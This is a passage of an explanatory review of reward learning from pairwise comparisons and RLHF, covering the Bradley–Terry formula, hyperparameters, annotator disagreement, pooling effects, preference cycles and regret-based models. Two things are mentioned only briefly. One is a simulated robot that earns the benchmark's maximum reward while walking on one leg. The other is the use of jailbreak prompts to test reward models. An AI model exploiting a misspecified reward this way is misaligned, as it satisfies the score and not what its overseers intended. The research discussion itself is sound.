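# The limits of human and simulated preferences in reward learning, and how far results depend on hyperparameters

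## How does a machine learn a reward from comparisons?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a program to behave as a person wants. The person looks at pairs of the program's behaviours and says which of each pair is better. Two research groups introduced the idea independently in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) then made it work with deep neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots. When people compare a language model's answers instead of a robot's movements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). How far the results can be trusted depends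 on details of the procedure that are easy to overlook.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent, the program being trained, acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it receives the current *state* (for a simulated robot, the positions and speeds of its joints) and chooses an *action* (how hard to drive each joint). It chooses using a rule called its *policy*, now usually a neural network. After every action the environment gives the agent a *reward*, a single number, and the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour is the *return*. Many algorithms use a discount factor to count later rewards slightly less. Training gradually changes the policy to increase the expected return.

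Writing a reward function is hard. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensors, and an agent can often score well on a simple one without doing what anybody wanted. This also happens on standard benchmarks. In *PEBBLE*, a paper named after its training method, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated two-legged robot on the benchmark's own reward, and it earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. A robot trained with 200 comparisons from a human used both legs.

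Christiano and colleagues found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, such as marks out of ten. On the simulated robots, a model trained to predict comparisons also worked much better than one trained to predict exact reward totals, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much in those tasks. On Atari, neither model was consistently better.

### The loop

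The agent acts, and the program stores what it does. At first the agent moves at random, so there is little to judge. PEBBLE therefore starts with a period of exploration without feedback, in which the agent earns an artificial reward for reaching states unlike those already stored.

Next the program cuts the stored behaviour into *segments*, short clips that are each a sequence of states and actions, and picks which ones to ask about. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. Longer clips were more useful individually but less useful per frame. When clips were very short, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at.

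A thousand segments make 499,500 pairs, which is too many to label. Methods therefore set a budget of comparisons for each round, as *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes, and need a rule for choosing the pairs. The simplest is to draw them at random. Christiano and colleagues instead trained three reward models and requested labels for the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made results worse. Lee and colleagues found that choosing uncertain pairs improved results on a four-legged robot but not on simpler ones.

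The *teacher*, the standard term for whoever or whatever supplies the labels, then compares the two clips. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors, gave them a short description of each task and told them to pick the clip "in which better things happen". Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The program records the answer as a pair of numbers: (1, 0) if the first clip is better, (0, 1) if the second is, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. If the teacher cannot compare the clips, the program discards them.

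From these labels the program fits a *reward model*, a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a number. The policy then trains on those numbers with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward model keeps changing as labels come in, so old scores go out of date. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose algorithms that learn only from fresh behaviour. PEBBLE instead reuses old behaviour, so the policy needs much less practice, and rescores all of it each time the reward model changes.

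Then the loop starts again, with clips from the improved agent. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all their labels at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. An offline variant omits the repetition. In the version that *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) studies, the agent learns only from a fixed store of behaviour and labels, with no further contact with the environment.

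The full loop can take little human time. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

### From labels to numbers

A label covers a whole clip, while the reward model has to score single steps. What connects the two is an assumption about how teachers choose, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write $\hat r(s,a)$ for the output of the reward model, and add it up over a segment $\sigma$ to get the segment's *partial return*, $\hat R(\sigma)=\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the teacher prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is

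$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)+\exp \hat R(\sigma^2)}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\hat R(\sigma^2)-\hat R(\sigma^1)\big)}.$$

Suppose the returns are 30 and 29. The difference is 1, and 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is about 0.73, so the teacher should prefer the first clip 73% of the time. Returns of 3 and 2 give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. A difference of 5 gives more than 99%, and no difference gives 50%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the gap in points between two players determines the predicted chance that one beats the other. Some versions add a temperature setting that rescales the difference. Halving the difference lowers the 73% to 62%.

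The formula allows for mistakes, but it predicts nearly all of them when the clips are close in reward. People also make mistakes when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a teacher answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 73% prediction to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

To fit the reward model, the program looks for network weights that minimise the cross-entropy loss over all labelled pairs,

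$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,y)}\Big[\,y_1\log P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)+y_2\log P(\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1)\Big],$$

where $y=(y_1,y_2)$ is the label. The loss is large when the model gave a low probability to what the teacher actually chose. With the clips at 30 and 29, a label in favour of the first adds 0.31 to the loss and a label in favour of the second adds 1.31. The surprising label also pushes harder on the weights: the pressure to change the difference between the two returns is 0.73 in that case, against 0.27 when the label agrees with the prediction. A tie adds least when the two returns are equal.

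The learned rewards don't measure a fixed quantity. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change any prediction for clips of equal length, so the zero point is arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues shifted the output to an average of zero and gave it a constant spread. In *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) refer to a utility function instead of a reward, arguing that what counts as optimal depends on the views of whoever gives the preferences.

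### Language models

For language models, the prompt serves as the state, and the comparison is between two whole responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual recipe. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers, have it write pairs of responses, ask people to choose between them, and fit a reward model to the choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was fitted to. The paper's proposed method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to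 the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption. Developers now use preference training alongside instruction tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Lambert sees its main contribution in style and in preferences that are hard to quantify.

### The settings

Every step of the loop involves choices. A *hyperparameter*, or setting, is a value that someone chooses before training and that training does not change. The table gives some of the hyperparameters from the two sets of robot experiments. The PEBBLE values are for walking and running tasks.

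| Step | Setting | Christiano and colleagues | PEBBLE, by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | Exploration before any labels | None | 10,000 steps |
| Choosing pairs | Segment length | 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps) | 50 steps |
| Choosing pairs | Selection rule | Most disagreement among reward models | Predictions closest to 50:50 |
| Labelling | Number of labels | 700 from people; 350, 700 or 1,400 from a program | 400, 700 or 1,400 |
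| Labelling | Timing | A quarter at the start, then at a falling rate | A batch every 20,000 steps |
| Fitting the reward model | Networks | Three, with two layers of 64 units | Three, with three layers of 256 units |
| Training the policy | Discount factor | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Training the policy | Value that changes with the task | Bonus for varied actions: 0.01, but 0.001 for the Swimmer robot | Learning rate: 0.001 for Cheetah, 0.0005 for Walker, 0.0001 for Quadruped |

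The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, differs by a factor of ten between two of the PEBBLE robots. DPO eliminates several of these settings by removing the steps that use them, and Rafailov and colleagues describe it as needing no significant tuning. It still has a learning rate and a coefficient β that sets the trade-off between fitting the pairs and staying near the starting model.

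### Where the loop is open to doubt

The loop treats a label as evidence of what people want, which assumes that the same person would give the same label again and that other people would agree. Christiano and colleagues suspected that inconsistency between contractors was one reason human labels did somewhat worse than a program's labels on several Atari games. Collecting more labels from more people does not solve this problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooled comparisons yield a single score that depends on how researchers sampled the pairs and on which label model and loss they used, rather than a neutral "human preference". People also may not judge a clip by its partial return. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) note in *SP3O* that most of the literature assumes they do, although earlier work found that the quality of a clip's end point also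 matters and proposed regret, the shortfall from optimal behaviour, as an alternative.

In most benchmark experiments, the teacher is a program rather than a person. It labels each pair using the *true reward*, which is the benchmark's own reward function. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark built on such simulated teachers, uses them because testing every candidate algorithm on people would take too long, and because nobody has access to a person's reward function to score the agent against. More recently, researchers have also used AI models as teachers, such as the vision-language model (a model that takes in both images and text) that compares robot clips in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*. A good result with either kind of teacher shows that the loop can recover the preferences expressed in the teacher's labels, but not whether it would recover a person's preferences.

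A method can look good because its hyperparameters were carefully tuned. In the B-Pref experiments, Lee and colleagues optimised all hyperparameters of all algorithms separately for each environment. This was possible because a benchmark has a true reward that can be used to score every attempt. Someone who wants to teach a robot a backflip has no such score to tune against, which is why they ask people to compare clips.

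## What does a reward model learn when people disagree?

People who compare the same two answers often disagree about which is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets of language-model comparisons in which several annotators judged every pair. Annotators made opposite choices on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which had four annotators per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. The HelpSteer2 figure includes pairs that the public release omits because the annotators disagreed too much. Both figures exclude splits in which no annotator had more than a slight preference.

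A reward model gives each answer a single number, so it combines people's conflicting labels into one ranking. Whether that ranking is meaningful depends on why people disagreed.

### Four reasons why labels conflict

Some disagreements come from mistakes, such as overlooking a factual error or clicking the wrong button, that the labeler would correct on a second look. Discussion should remove most of these. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) mentions early work on summaries that reported 95% agreement after discussion, but advises caution about the figure. That seems right, since people may also give way in a discussion without changing their minds.

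People also disagree with themselves. In an experiment for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons in total after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side 68% of the time. The conditions favoured consistency, because the answers responded to participants' own past questions to ChatGPT and the researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is about eleven points either way, but even at the top of that range, participants would change about one choice in five.

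Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found more extreme cases in PRISM, a dataset in which people score a model's answers from 0 to 100. One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, as 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the same person gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as *non-attitudes*, a term from survey research for answers that people give without having an opinion, and 14 as *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. These shares describe only the inconsistent cases and depend on the researchers' reading of each exchange. Scoring consistently on a 100-point scale may also be harder than choosing consistently between two answers.

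People also disagree because their tastes and values differ. Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of the divided pairs and noted the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair. They listed length as a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, when asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one model wrote 53 words and another wrote 356. Formatting and unclear prompts were also common causes, while errors in the answers were listed for only 14% and 24% of the samples, respectively. They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not mistakes. However, their method can't rule out careless clicks, because these leave no trace in the text.

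Some of the differences concern values rather than format. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person was asked everyday questions and chose between answers selected to reflect different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country.

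Annotators who seem to disagree about values may instead be reading the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each would give the same answers if asked again. This kind of disagreement is resolved by asking a clearer question rather than by modeling diverse values.

Finally, some pairs are too close to judge reliably. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had first called an answer "much better" chose it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for those who had called it "slightly better". In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared machine-generated research ideas and could call a tie. Two people gave the same verdict in only 44% of cases, but they picked opposite winners in 10%. In the other 46%, one person picked a winner and the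 other called a tie.

Collecting more labels averages out slips if they are as likely to go one way as the other, but not if the unreliable labels lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. Part of this gap may come from the scale, because somebody who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The paper leaves open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

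### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who choose at random between two answers agree half the time, so an agreement rate of 73% is less impressive than it sounds. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. It extends an older measure for two raters to any number of them, as *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) explains. The formula is

$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e},$$

where $P$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose three annotators each label four comparisons:

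| Comparison | Votes for the left answer | Votes for the right answer | Pairs of annotators who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |

The average of the last column is $P=(1+1+\tfrac13+\tfrac13)/4=0.67$. Each side received six of the twelve votes, so two votes drawn at random match with probability $P_e=0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$. Kappa is then 0.17/0.5, or 0.33.

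Kappa can mislead when one label is rare. If three annotators answer ten yes-or-no questions, and three of the questions get a single "yes" each, pairs of annotators agree 80% of the time. But 27 of the 30 votes are "no", so chance agreement is 82% and kappa is −0.11. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports a milder case, in which annotators said "yes" to one question only 11.8% of the time. Kappa was 0.411, while a measure that depends less on how common each label is gave 0.846. Choices between two answers usually split more evenly. On those, the same annotators agreed 72.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.421.

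That 72% is close to the agreement rates in early work on training language models from comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed with each other on 73% of summary pairs, as did the researchers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the labellers who supplied the training data agreed 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

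How often annotators agree depends more on the criterion they judge by than on the year of the study. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, annotators agreed on 70% of comparisons for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 pairs of answers. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that also handles ordered scales and missing ratings, was 0.118.

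Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that annotators were careless, because people can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, rather than which they preferred. Alpha between people was only 0.373 for overall similarity, but individuals gave stable ratings when a pair came back later in reverse order.

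### What pooling throws away

Suppose 70% of people always prefer answer A and the other 30% always prefer answer B. A Bradley–Terry model fits the same gap between the two scores as it would if every person picked A 70% of the time, because 70% of the pooled labels favor A in both cases. The gap is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

The difference matters to a developer because in the divided population, B would always serve 30% of users better, and a system that could identify those users could give it to them. The undecided population has no such group to identify.

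Agreement between annotators doesn't distinguish the two populations either, because two people picked at random give the same label with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% in both. Asking the same person twice does, because everyone in the divided population repeats their choice, while people in the undecided one do so only 58% of the time. The repeat experiments therefore matter, even though they are small.

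The same ambiguity affects an argument for majority voting. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority label of three labellers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Voting could produce this rise by averaging out mistakes, but real differences in preference could produce it too. If everybody, researchers included, mislabels 17% of pairs, two people agree about 72% of the time, and a majority of three agrees with a fourth person about 78% of the time. The same numbers follow if nobody makes mistakes and, on every pair, 17% of people really prefer the less popular answer.

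Most datasets can't be used to settle this question. Zhang, Milli and colleagues point out that two widely used ones, Anthropic's HH (helpful and harmless) data and PRISM, have only one annotator per prompt. Their own dataset, Community Alignment, has at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts.

In practice, reward models lose even more information about disagreement than the arithmetic requires. A pooled fit should at least give a divided pair a smaller reward gap than a unanimous one. Using 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how often a reward model gave a smaller gap to a seriously divided pair than to a pair with high agreement. Ordinary Bradley–Terry models did so 44% to 49% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Part of the cause is the common practice of training on the majority label, which treats a three-to-one split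 as a plain win. But training on every individual label only made the models less confident overall, not on the divided pairs in particular. These scores therefore push a language model trained on them as strongly towards one side of a divided question as towards the right answer to a settled one.

### How the majority's favourite can lose

With three answers, pooling people's preferences can reverse the order. Suppose 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes. A then wins a majority vote against either B or C by 60 to 40.

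A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, so its average win rate is 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. C wins 40% against A and 0% against B, an average of 20%. If every pair appears equally often in the data, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives C a reward of 0, A 1.24 and B 1.55, so an agent that maximises this reward will produce B.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first answer | Prediction of the fitted model |
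|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model scores B above A even though A wins 60% of their comparisons, and more data of the same kind won't correct this. The three scores have to fit three percentages at once, and B's unanimous win over C raises B's score. Without C in the data, the model would score A above B by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Including C, which is nobody's first choice, therefore reverses the order of A and B.

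Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this holds in general. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, the annotator's mood or the instructions in force that day. When labels depend on hidden context, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the answers by their average chance of beating the alternatives. This rule is known in voting theory as the *Borda count*, which gives candidates points according to their place on each ballot. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score, conditions that real reward models satisfy only roughly.

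The Borda winner may be a reasonable choice. In the example, everybody ranks B first or second, while 40% of people rank A last, and many would call B the better compromise. But developers end up with this voting rule without having chosen it, and it rewards tactical labelling. If the people who favour A pretend to prefer C to B, B's average drops to 0.4, C's rises to 0.5, and A wins with 0.6.

The Borda count also doesn't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users find the information a nuisance and lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing it, while 20% gain 10 units, the average gain is 1.2 units. But 80% of the labels favour leaving the information out, so the chatbot learns to omit it. Siththaranjan and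 colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

If the hidden context adds independent random error of the same kind to every answer, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. Random mistakes can meet this condition, but differences in taste generally don't, because they favour some answers over others.

### Preference cycles

Sometimes no set of scores can match the majority preference on every pair of answers. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majorities, A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although every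 pair divides two to one. The cycle comes from combining the votes, since each person's own preferences are consistent.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) argues that such cycles become nearly certain when there are many candidate answers. The proof splits the answers into groups of three and shows that each group has at least some fixed chance of containing a cycle, so the chance that no group contains one shrinks towards zero as the number of groups grows. If three people rank three answers at random, for example, a cycle appears 1 time in 18. With thirty answers split into ten groups, the chance that at least one group contains a cycle is 44%. The result depends on assumptions about how preferences arise, and people do not rank answers at random. Cycles are rarer when nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to a wrong one.

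Preference models can handle cycles by modelling comparisons directly instead of scoring each answer. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes such models, along with methods that look for an equilibrium, a way of answering that no alternative beats on average. For the three-person cycle, that means giving each answer a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. A model of comparisons needs no information about the annotators, but it treats them as a single crowd. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) instead fits several consistent rankings to pooled choices and recovers the orderings behind an apparent cycle, but the choices come from language models, not people.

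### A separate reward for each group

A more direct response is to stop pooling and fit one reward model per group, which requires a record of which group each label came from. The HH data has such a record, because annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and the dataset shows which instruction applied to each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on this data and tested them on *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 3.7% of the time, and one trained on the combined labels did so 25.1% of the time. However, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. With two separate models, a developer could decide how to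 weigh the two goals.

When groups of people hold different values, the answers they compare must also differ in those values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used four training methods, including DPO, to try to steer language models towards traditional, secular, security-minded or self-expressive values. The methods largely failed when answers were sampled in the usual way, even from 21 different models, because nearly all the answers leaned secular and self-expressive. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers that represented diverse values. For the methods that retrain the model, the win rate against the original model rose from near 50% to between 70% and 90%. Another language model, GPT-4o, supplied the preference labels and judged the results. The experiment shows that a consistently held value can be learned from suitable pairs, but it didn't test how well the methods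 would cope with real people, who are less consistent.

Personalised methods estimate a separate reward for each user. Adikari and colleagues describe one that infers a user's type from a few labels, without predefined groups. It still requires a record of which labels came from the same person, and that person's preferences must be stable. If they aren't, the method fits a personal reward to changes of mind. According to *Diverging Preferences*, earlier work on such reward models relied on simulated disagreement, in which the researchers decided which features people disagreed about and how often.

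### A range of scores instead of one

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which doesn't need to know who gave which label. The reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. In the simpler version this is a bell curve with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

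where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the prediction is 76%. If both spreads are 3, it falls to 59%. The model can therefore account for divided labels on an answer by widening its range and leaving the mean alone.

In a first test on artificial data, where a hidden factor affected only some of the options, the method gave those options wide ranges of scores. On the HH data, the answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores with the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 with the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 with the mixture. The method had thus detected the conflict between the two instructions without any record of them.

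The ranges can also make training more cautious. When a second version of the method compared answers by the bottom of the range instead of the mean, it preferred the harmful answer on 13.4% of the jailbreak prompts, against 25.1% for the ordinary reward model, but lost two points of accuracy on helpfulness. The same version preferred the harmful answer on 32.1% of the prompts when it compared by the mean, so the improvement came from using the bottom of the range, not from the new way of fitting.

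Two conflicting instructions are an easy case. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the original method on the more varied disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It distinguished pairs people disagreed on from pairs they agreed on 55% and 57% of the time, respectively, and was much worse than an ordinary reward model at predicting which answer people preferred. Their own version, which trains on several labels per pair and uses the difference between slight and strong preferences, reached 62% and 58% while matching the ordinary model's accuracy at predicting preferences. A variant that predicts the full spread of one-to-five ratings reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These are modest gains over the 50% expected by chance.

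A range also shows that an answer divides opinion, but not why. For a single pair of answers, A and B, the distribution is the same whether 70% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, or everyone chooses A 70% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues count a person's random errors as hidden context too, so their method deliberately treats these cases alike.

### Several teachers with conflicting aims

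LEMUR, the method that Adikari and colleagues propose, fits a separate reward model to each teacher's labels of a simulated robot's behaviour. With the running robot Cheetah, for example, one teacher likes speed and another prefers a slow gait that saves energy. LEMUR then trains six policies at the same time, each on a different weighted mix of the learned rewards, so one policy may serve mainly the first teacher while another gives both equal weight. The policies learn from a shared store of behaviour, which LEMUR rescores as in PEBBLE. Each teacher can then pick the compromise that suits them best.

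The method requires knowing which teacher gave each label. In its standard form, it also requires the exact weight that each teacher puts on each component of the reward, such as 60% on speed and 40% on energy. It varies these weights slightly from one question to the next, and the teacher has to answer accordingly. A program can do that, but a person could hardly state such weights, let alone follow them. In an additional experiment on Cheetah, the learner still found useful compromises without being given the weights, though its returns were somewhat lower and more variable.

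Most of the tests used two simulated teachers, and some used three or four. On Cheetah, LEMUR reached over 90% of the return that the same agent got when trained on the teachers' true rewards, even when the teachers' weights were as far apart as 90/10 and 10/90. Agents trained on pooled labels, or on the average of the two learned rewards, hardly improved in any of the four environments.

That last comparison is hard to interpret. LEMUR's score for each teacher is the return of the best of its six policies for that teacher, while the pooling and averaging agents have only one policy each. It is also odd that averaging failed so badly, since averaging a 60/40 teacher and a 40/60 teacher gives a 50/50 reward, which an agent should be able to learn from. LEMUR's own performance dropped most when its shared store of behaviour was removed, so the single agents may have struggled partly because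 they learned alone. PbMORL, which pools the feedback but also trains six policies, is a fairer comparison. On a standard measure of the quality and variety of a set of policies, LEMUR clearly beat PbMORL on the one-legged Hopper robot, and the two were within the margin of error in the other three environments.

LEMUR's authors also tested it with themselves as the teachers. Two teachers each labelled 200 pairs of clips in under half an hour. Written instructions told one to prefer fast running and the other to prefer calm, low-effort movement. LEMUR produced a gait between the two. This shows that the procedure works with human labels, but the teachers' disagreement came from their instructions, and each knew in advance what to prefer. If two people share a robot, someone must still choose which of the six policies it will run.

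## What are people judging when they compare two behaviours?

A reward model can learn the wrong reward even from a person who never makes a mistake or changes their mind. The usual formula treats each label as evidence about which clip contains more reward. If the person compares clips in some other way, that assumption is wrong, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help.

### Partial return and regret

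Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a goal and −1 for each step, and starts three steps away. In one clip it moves two steps closer, and in another it moves two steps further away. It doesn't reach the goal in either clip, so both have a partial return of −2. A Bradley–Terry model based on partial return therefore predicts an even split, although most people would surely prefer the clip where the agent moves closer.

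Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge by *regret* instead: how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour from the same starting state. Write $V^*(s)$ for the *value* of a state, the highest return an agent can still earn from there. In a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, the regret of a segment $\sigma$ that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_T$ is

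$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\big(R(\sigma)+V^*(s_T)\big),$$

where $R(\sigma)$ is the partial return. The bracket adds what the agent earned during the clip to the most it can earn afterwards. Three steps from the goal, the value is 10 − 3 = 7.

| Clip | Partial return | Value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps closer | −2 | 9 | 7 − (−2 + 9) = 0 |
| One step closer, one step back | −2 | 7 | 7 − (−2 + 7) = 2 |
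| Two steps away | −2 | 5 | 7 − (−2 + 5) = 4 |

The regret model keeps the Bradley–Terry formula and replaces each partial return with the negative of the regret. The approaching agent has a regret of 0 and the other agent has a regret of 4, so a person who judges this way prefers the approaching agent with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98%.

In a deterministic task, the two models make the same predictions if both clips start in the same state and run until the task ends, because no further reward is available. They differ most on short clips from tasks that give reward only at the end. In chess, a clip from the middle of a game has a partial return of zero whether the player captures a queen or loses one.

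Partial return can also favour the wrong clip. Knox and colleagues describe a car speeding towards a brick wall in a clip that stops just before the crash. In a second clip, a car that was about to crash swerves and only scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher partial return because it leaves out the crash, while the second includes the penalty for the scrape.

Judging by regret is harder, because the person has to recognise good play. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less realistic when people know little about the task. When outcomes depend partly on chance, they define regret so that a sound decision has zero regret even if it turns out badly. By this definition, buying a lottery ticket is a mistake even if the ticket wins. They suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how they are asked.

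### The delivery task

To find out which rule people follow, researchers need to know what reward people have in mind, so Knox and colleagues taught participants the reward. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and showed them how to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50, and either one ended the trip. Each step cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A roadblock cost another $1, and a coin earned $1.

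After some practice, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or who ever preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Bad driving was easy to spot, but the best route was hard to work out from most positions, so participants could judge regret only roughly.

Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. Given the true reward and a fitted scaling factor, the regret model had an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model therefore typically gave a probability of about 57% to the answer a person chose, compared with 54% for the partial return model and 50% for guessing. Neither model describes people's choices closely. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because each answer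 of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 under any of these models.

A more direct check compared pairs with the same difference in partial return. Among these pairs, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position had improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

The researchers then learned a reward from the labels under each model, computed the best policy for that reward and scored the policy on the true reward. They counted a policy as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1. With samples of about 18 to 90 labels, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often. With about 180 or more, both models always produced them, though the regret model's policies nearly always scored slightly higher.

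That near-tie makes partial return look better than it is. Knox and colleagues collected part of the data specifically to help the partial return model, choosing pairs to make up for a known weakness. Without those pairs, the model did worse than random driving.

In a separate test on 100 randomly generated maps, each model learned from artificial labels that followed its own rule exactly. The regret model reached near-optimal driving more often at every dataset size. Labels based on regret therefore seem to carry more information, whether or not people label that way.

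The drawback is that a clip's regret is hard to compute, because it depends on the best possible behaviour under a reward that is still being learned and changes with every update. Knox and colleagues approximated that behaviour from a set of policies computed in advance, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features such as coins and roadblocks. This is manageable on a ten-by-ten grid but much harder for a simulated robot.

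### Training the people instead

Partial return is simpler to work with, and most existing methods assume it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) therefore kept the algorithm and instead tried to get people to judge the way it assumes. They used the delivery task again, with a control group in each experiment.

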